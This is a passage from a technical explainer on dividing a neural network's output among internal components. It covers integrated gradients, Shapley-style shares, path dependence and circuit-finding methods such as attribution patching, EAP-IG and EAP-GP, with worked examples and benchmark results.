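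share of i = (natural activation − reference value) × ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂hᵢ at α) dα

In the example, h₁ and h₂ both equal α on this path, so y = ReLU(3α − 1). The output stays at 0 until α = 1/3. After that, its slope is 1 with respect to h₁ and 2 with respect to h₂. The shares are therefore 2/3 × 1 = 2/3 and 2/3 × 2 = 4/3.

Both methods divide the same total of 2, so using the intermediate states changes only each component's share. They agree whenever the output is linear in each component with the others held fixed, because the Shapley value is the same average slope computed on Owen's multilinear extension.

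Sundararajan, Taly and Yan applied the integral to neural networks in 2017 and called the method integrated gradients. They used it to divide a network's output among its input features, such as the pixels of a photograph, often with a black image as the reference. The method can also be applied to activations, to divide an output among internal components.

### Why the total is safe and the shares are not

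Along any path from the ablated state to the intact one, the chain rule splits the output's rate of change into one term per component:

dy/dt = (∂y/∂h₁)(dh₁/dt) + (∂y/∂h₂)(dh₂/dt)

Integrating the left side gives the output at the end minus the output at the start, regardless of the path between them. Integrating the two terms on the right gives the two shares. The shares must add up to that difference, but the difference does not determine how large each share is.

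In the example, the output starts to rise when the path crosses the line h₁ + 2h₂ = 1. If h₁ equals c at the crossing and neither component ever decreases, h₁ gets 1 − c and h₂ gets 1 + c. The total is 2 for every c, but the shares can be anywhere between (0, 2) and (1, 1):

| Route from ablated to intact | Share of h₁ | Share of h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Restore h₁, then h₂ | 0 | 2 |
| Restore h₂, then h₁ | 1 | 1 |
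| Average of those two (Shapley) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Straight line (Aumann–Shapley) | 0.67 | 1.33 |

The path matters because components interact. For a smooth output, the difference between h₁'s shares on two paths equals the mixed second derivative, ∂²y/∂h₁∂h₂, integrated over the area between the paths. If y = 3h₁h₂, that derivative is 3 everywhere. The straight line and the route that restores h₁ first enclose an area of one half, so h₁'s share differs by 1.5 between them. If the output is a sum of separate functions of each component, the mixed derivative is zero and every path gives the same shares.

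Practical calculations replace the integral with a sum over a few points, so the shares may not add up exactly to the total. With five points at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, four lie above the threshold in the example, and the shares come out as 0.8 and 1.6, which sum to 2.4. With 50 points, they sum to 2.04. The error can be much larger when the path scales a whole state towards zero before a normalizer that ignores scale, because nearly all of the change then occurs close to α = 0.

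### The objection from unnatural states

The credits assigned to components can add up to the correct total and still be badly misleading. If the gradients in the middle of the path reflect behaviour that natural inputs never trigger, they can shift credit from one component to another without changing the total.

Suppose natural inputs only ever produce the states (0, 0) and (1, 1). Three networks could then behave identically on all of them:

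| Later computation | Output at (0, 0) | Output at (1, 1) | Shares on the straight path |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(h₁ + 2h₂ − 1) | 0 | 2 | 0.67 and 1.33 |
| h₁ + h₂ | 0 | 2 | 1 and 1 |
| 2h₁ | 0 | 2 | 2 and 0 |

The shares differ only because the networks respond differently to states that never occur. Someone who wants to know how a network works on natural inputs could reasonably doubt that those responses should count.

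One reply is that all-or-none lesions can be unnatural too. Here, Shapley values would use the outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur either. Which method uses more natural states depends on how the components normally vary.

The table also suggests that the objection rules out too much. When two components always change together, no natural input can show which of them the output depends on. An experimenter has to change one without the other, and doing so correctly shows that the third network doesn't read h₂. The objection is stronger for the first network, where the division of credit depends on the exact position of a threshold that natural inputs never approach gradually.

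Another reply is that the axioms behind these methods don't require the states along the path to be natural. They require that the shares sum to the total, that a component with no effect on the output gets no share, and that two networks computing the same function give the same shares. A symmetry axiom requires equal shares for interchangeable components with equal values. Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, note that every path method satisfies the standard axioms except possibly symmetry, and that only the straight path satisfies symmetry for every function.

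This reply is correct, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to read the shares as a description of normal operation. "The same function" means the same output at every state, including unnatural ones. The three networks above compute different functions, so the axioms allow them to have different shares even though they behave identically in normal operation.

### One gradient instead of an integral

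Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching in an activation from a second (corrupted) prompt without using intermediate states. It multiplies the change in the activation by the gradient at the clean state. This replaces the dose-response curve with a straight line that has the curve's slope at the intact end. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applies the method to edges, the connections that carry one component's output into another. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every edge, whereas exact patching needs a separate run for each.

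These are estimates of the effect of each ablation on its own, not of its share of a total. In the worked example, the gradients at the intact state are 1 and 2. Ablating h₁ alone lowers the output by 1, and ablating h₂ alone lowers it by 2. Attribution patching therefore estimates both effects exactly, even though they sum to 3 and ablating both together lowers the output by only 2.

The estimates were much less accurate in a real model. Syed and colleagues compared them with exact patching in a small model that completes Python docstrings (descriptions that programmers attach to functions). The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and the line of best fit had a slope of 0.53, so the estimates were typically about twice as large as the real effects.

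To see why, they took one outlying edge and moved its activation gradually from the clean value to the corrupted one. The logit difference followed a concave curve. It rose steeply at first, but the slope then decreased, so the total increase was small and the slope at the clean end greatly overestimated it. The other outliers they examined had the same shape. Because the clean state is natural, a gradient there can accurately describe the network's immediate response, but it can still poorly predict the effect of a full ablation.

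Despite these errors, on two of three tasks, ranking edges by attribution patching recovered circuits that researchers had found by hand better than a method based on exact patching did. A method can therefore find circuits well while estimating individual effects badly, so results on any circuit-finding benchmark are limited evidence about the accuracy of shares.

### Averaging gradients over blended inputs

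A single gradient fails completely if the curve is flat at the clean end. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, found such a case in GPT-2 small on a subject-verb agreement task. Attribution patching missed an essential edge from the input to the first MLP block, and circuits built from its scores recovered none of the model's performance until they included 1,000 edges.

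Their alternative, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), runs the network on blends of the clean and corrupted prompts' embeddings. It averages the gradients at five points and multiplies the average by the difference between the component's clean and corrupted activations. Across six tasks, its circuits preserved the model's behaviour at least as well as those from a single gradient. When the task was to name a capital's country, the advantage was at least 0.2 on a scale where 1 means full recovery. On the task with Mary and John, circuits from both methods levelled off at about 0.6, while those based on exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

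The scores from EAP-IG are not exactly Aumann–Shapley shares, because a component's activation may not change at a constant rate as the input changes. For example, the earlier component computes h = min(1, 2x) from an input x between 0 and 1, and the output is y = ReLU(2h − 1). The slope of y with respect to h is 2 once x passes 0.25, so its average over the path is 1.5. EAP-IG multiplies this average by the full change in h, which is 1, and gives the component a score of 1.5, although the output changes by only 1. The score is too high because h reaches its final value halfway along the path, but the average still includes the slope over the second half. Blending h itself, rather than x, gives the correct total of 1.

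The improvement also doesn't come from estimating the integral precisely. Hanna and colleagues cite a recommendation of 20 to 300 steps for integrated gradients, yet three steps were nearly as good as five or more for finding circuits. EAP-IG's estimates of single-edge effects were not consistently closer to the exact values than estimates from one gradient, but they correlated better with those values and were better at identifying the few dozen edges that mattered most.

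The most informative comparison for partial lesions is with a simpler baseline that averages two gradients, one from the clean prompt and one from the corrupted prompt, with no blending. EAP-IG beat this baseline only on subject–verb agreement. On the other five tasks, the gradients at unnatural midpoints apparently did little harm but also added little. Most of the gain over attribution patching came from using gradients from both prompts.

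### Blended inputs against blended activations

The other way to average gradients is to blend activations directly, which puts the network in partially lesioned states. The common version does this one layer at a time, so it repeats the steps for every layer. If partly ablated activations were especially misleading, blending inputs might work better, since the network then computes its own activations from each blend.

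Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared the two on four language models in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They ranked edges with each method, built circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and replaced activations outside each circuit with those from a second prompt. They then measured how much of the logit difference each circuit recovered. Their performance score is the area under the recovery curve, and higher is better. It can exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out parts that lower the right answer's logit. Their distance score is the area between the curve and full recovery, and lower is better.

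| Task and model | Performance, inputs | Performance, activations | Distance, inputs | Distance, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | 1.85 | 1.82 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Mary and John, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.63 | 1.63 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Mary and John, Gemma 2 2B | 3.20 | 2.07 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Mary and John, Llama 3.1 8B | 2.08 | 1.60 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
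| Questions about colours, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.16 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Questions about colours, Gemma 2 2B | 1.64 | 1.57 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Questions about colours, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.05 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Easy science questions, Gemma 2 2B | 1.53 | 1.70 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Easy science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.04 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

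Blending inputs has the better performance score in nine of the eleven rows, the worse score in one, and a tie in one. Its distance score is better in three rows, worse in four, and tied in four. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit. In that model, blending activations was better at ranking the circuit's edges above the others, scoring 0.81 against 0.71, where 1 is perfect.

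The best evidence against blending activations comes from the science questions, where a single gradient at the clean state gave Llama distance scores of 0.11 and 0.18, much better than the 0.30 and 0.37 from blending. Adding gradients from partly ablated states therefore made the circuits worse, as one would expect if those states were misleading.

However, the comparison doesn't show that unnatural states are the cause. Blended inputs are unnatural too, because an embedding halfway between "Mary" and "Max" belongs to no token, and it affects every later component. The methods also measure different things. Blending one layer's activations divides the effect of patching that layer while the rest of the network starts from the clean prompt. Blending inputs changes every layer at once and, as the example with h = min(1, 2x) shows, doesn't divide any exact total.

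A method can also measure effects accurately and still score badly on the benchmark. On the model with the known circuit, exact patching of each edge scored 0.28, worse than a random ranking at 0.44. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the small number of examples they could run for exact patching may have contributed, and that the effects of patching edges separately may be poor predictors of the effect of patching them together. A test of unnatural states would have to divide the same quantity each time and vary only the path.

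### Paths through natural states

*Manifold Integrated Gradients* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2024) replaces the straight line with a path through realistic inputs. The method trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a short list of numbers and rebuilds them. The rebuilt images form a curved surface, and the method integrates the classifier's gradients along a shortest path, or geodesic, on that surface. The intermediate images look like blurry animals or flowers gradually taking shape, rather than a photograph brightening from black.

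On photographs of pets, the error in predicting how the output responds to large input changes was 7.65 with the straight path and 1.86 with the new method. The shares' sensitivity to tiny input changes fell from 0.87 to 0.17. The shares were also more robust to images designed to distort them, but Zaher and colleagues designed those images to attack the straight path, so the test favours the new method.

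The shares still sum to the total, because the path connects two fixed ends. But the method no longer guarantees symmetry for every function, and it depends on how well the autoencoder has learned the surface. Zaher and colleagues also trained the classifiers on the autoencoder's rebuilt images, which someone explaining an existing model would not normally want to do.

The original objection applies even when every state on the path is natural. Suppose h₁ and h₂ are always equal on natural inputs and take every value from 0 to 1. Every state on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is then natural, and a network that computes h₁ + h₂ has the same output at each point as one that computes 2h₁. Yet h₁ and h₂ get shares of (1, 1) in the first network and (2, 0) in the second, because ∂y/∂h₁ measures how the output would change if h₁ changed alone, which never happens on natural inputs. Even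 on a path that stays on the manifold, each partial derivative describes a small step off it.

### Paths chosen by the network's response

Other methods choose a path by how the output behaves along it. Salek and Enguehard propose geodesic integrated gradients, which looks for a path that avoids steep gradients. They define a path's length by how much the output changes along it. For a network with a single output, this is the total size of the output's rises and falls, so all paths on which the output never falls are equally short. These include every path in the worked example's table of shares, so path length can't be used to choose between (0, 2) and (1, 1).

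Their procedure for low-dimensional data is more selective because it multiplies distance by the size of the gradient. In the example, the path with the smallest total crosses the threshold at (0.6, 0.2) and takes the shortest line from there to (1, 1), which gives shares of 0.4 and 1.6. For images they use a different approximation, whose setting balances avoiding steep regions against staying near the straight line. On photographs, removing the pixels this method ranked highest reduced the classifier's confidence more than removing those chosen by competing methods. The path can go through unrealistic images because nothing in the procedure refers to the data.

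Salek and Enguehard also propose that positive and negative shares should not cancel, and state a theorem that this holds exactly when the path is a geodesic. The theorem fails for y = 2h₁ − h₂, where the shares are 2 and −1 on every path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so their sizes sum to 3 while the output changes by 1. Ruling out cancellation would be undesirable anyway for circuits such as the one for Mary and John, where heads 10.7 and 11.10 make the right answer less likely.

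EAP-GP does nearly the opposite and avoids flat regions. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that the gradient for one edge, on the task with Mary and John, was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the straight path. Flat stretches add nothing to the integral, so they do no harm when it is computed exactly. But when a method samples only five points, those that fall on flat stretches provide little information. EAP-GP therefore takes each step in the direction that moves the model's output fastest towards its value on the corrupted prompt.

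With 97.5% of GPT-2 small's edges removed, the resulting circuit recovered 80.1% of the model's performance on that task, compared with 62.4% for EAP-IG and 56.9% for a single gradient. The gap was smaller on a task about choosing a later year, at 99.8% against 97.6%. EAP-GP took almost five times as long as EAP-IG.

EAP-GP improves the ranking of edges but loses completeness, so it is better understood as a way to rank edges than as a way to divide credit. Zhang and colleagues multiply the average gradient along a bent path by the straight-line difference between the path's intended ends. This product is not a path integral, so the scores need not sum to the change in output. The steps also all have the same length, and the update rule does not guarantee that the last one ends at the corrupted state. Using more than five steps sometimes made the circuits worse, whereas a converging integral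 should become more accurate with more steps.

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) starts from an image classifier's prediction and moves it towards equal probability for every class, along the shortest path under a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. At each step, the method searches for a change to the image that produces the next prediction. Equal probability for every class represents "no information", in place of a black or blurred reference image.

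One test of *FRInGe* measured whether the sizes of the pixels' shares matched changes in the model's confidence as pixels were revealed in order of importance. *FRInGe* had the best average among eleven methods on five of six image classifiers. On ResNet-18 it scored 0.597, compared with 0.443 for ordinary integrated gradients. A method that integrates over blurred images did better than *FRInGe* on a test that depends only on the order of the pixels.

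If the search stops before the prediction reaches equal probabilities, the shares sum to the change between the original image and the image where the search stopped. Martino and Tschiatschek also had to add terms that keep the images smooth. Without these terms, the intermediate images became speckled and the scores fell, so well-behaved predictions along a path do not guarantee natural inputs. They tested only image classifiers, and a language model would need a different kind of smoothing.

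*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) finds circuits without using a path. It computes gradients with respect to the model's weights on ordinary paraphrases of a prompt, then ranks components by how strongly they contribute to the directions those gradients share. It reports results comparable to or better than those of attribution patching and its variants on twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The method needs no corrupted prompt or partial lesion, but because it only ranks components, it cannot measure how much of a logit difference each one accounts for.
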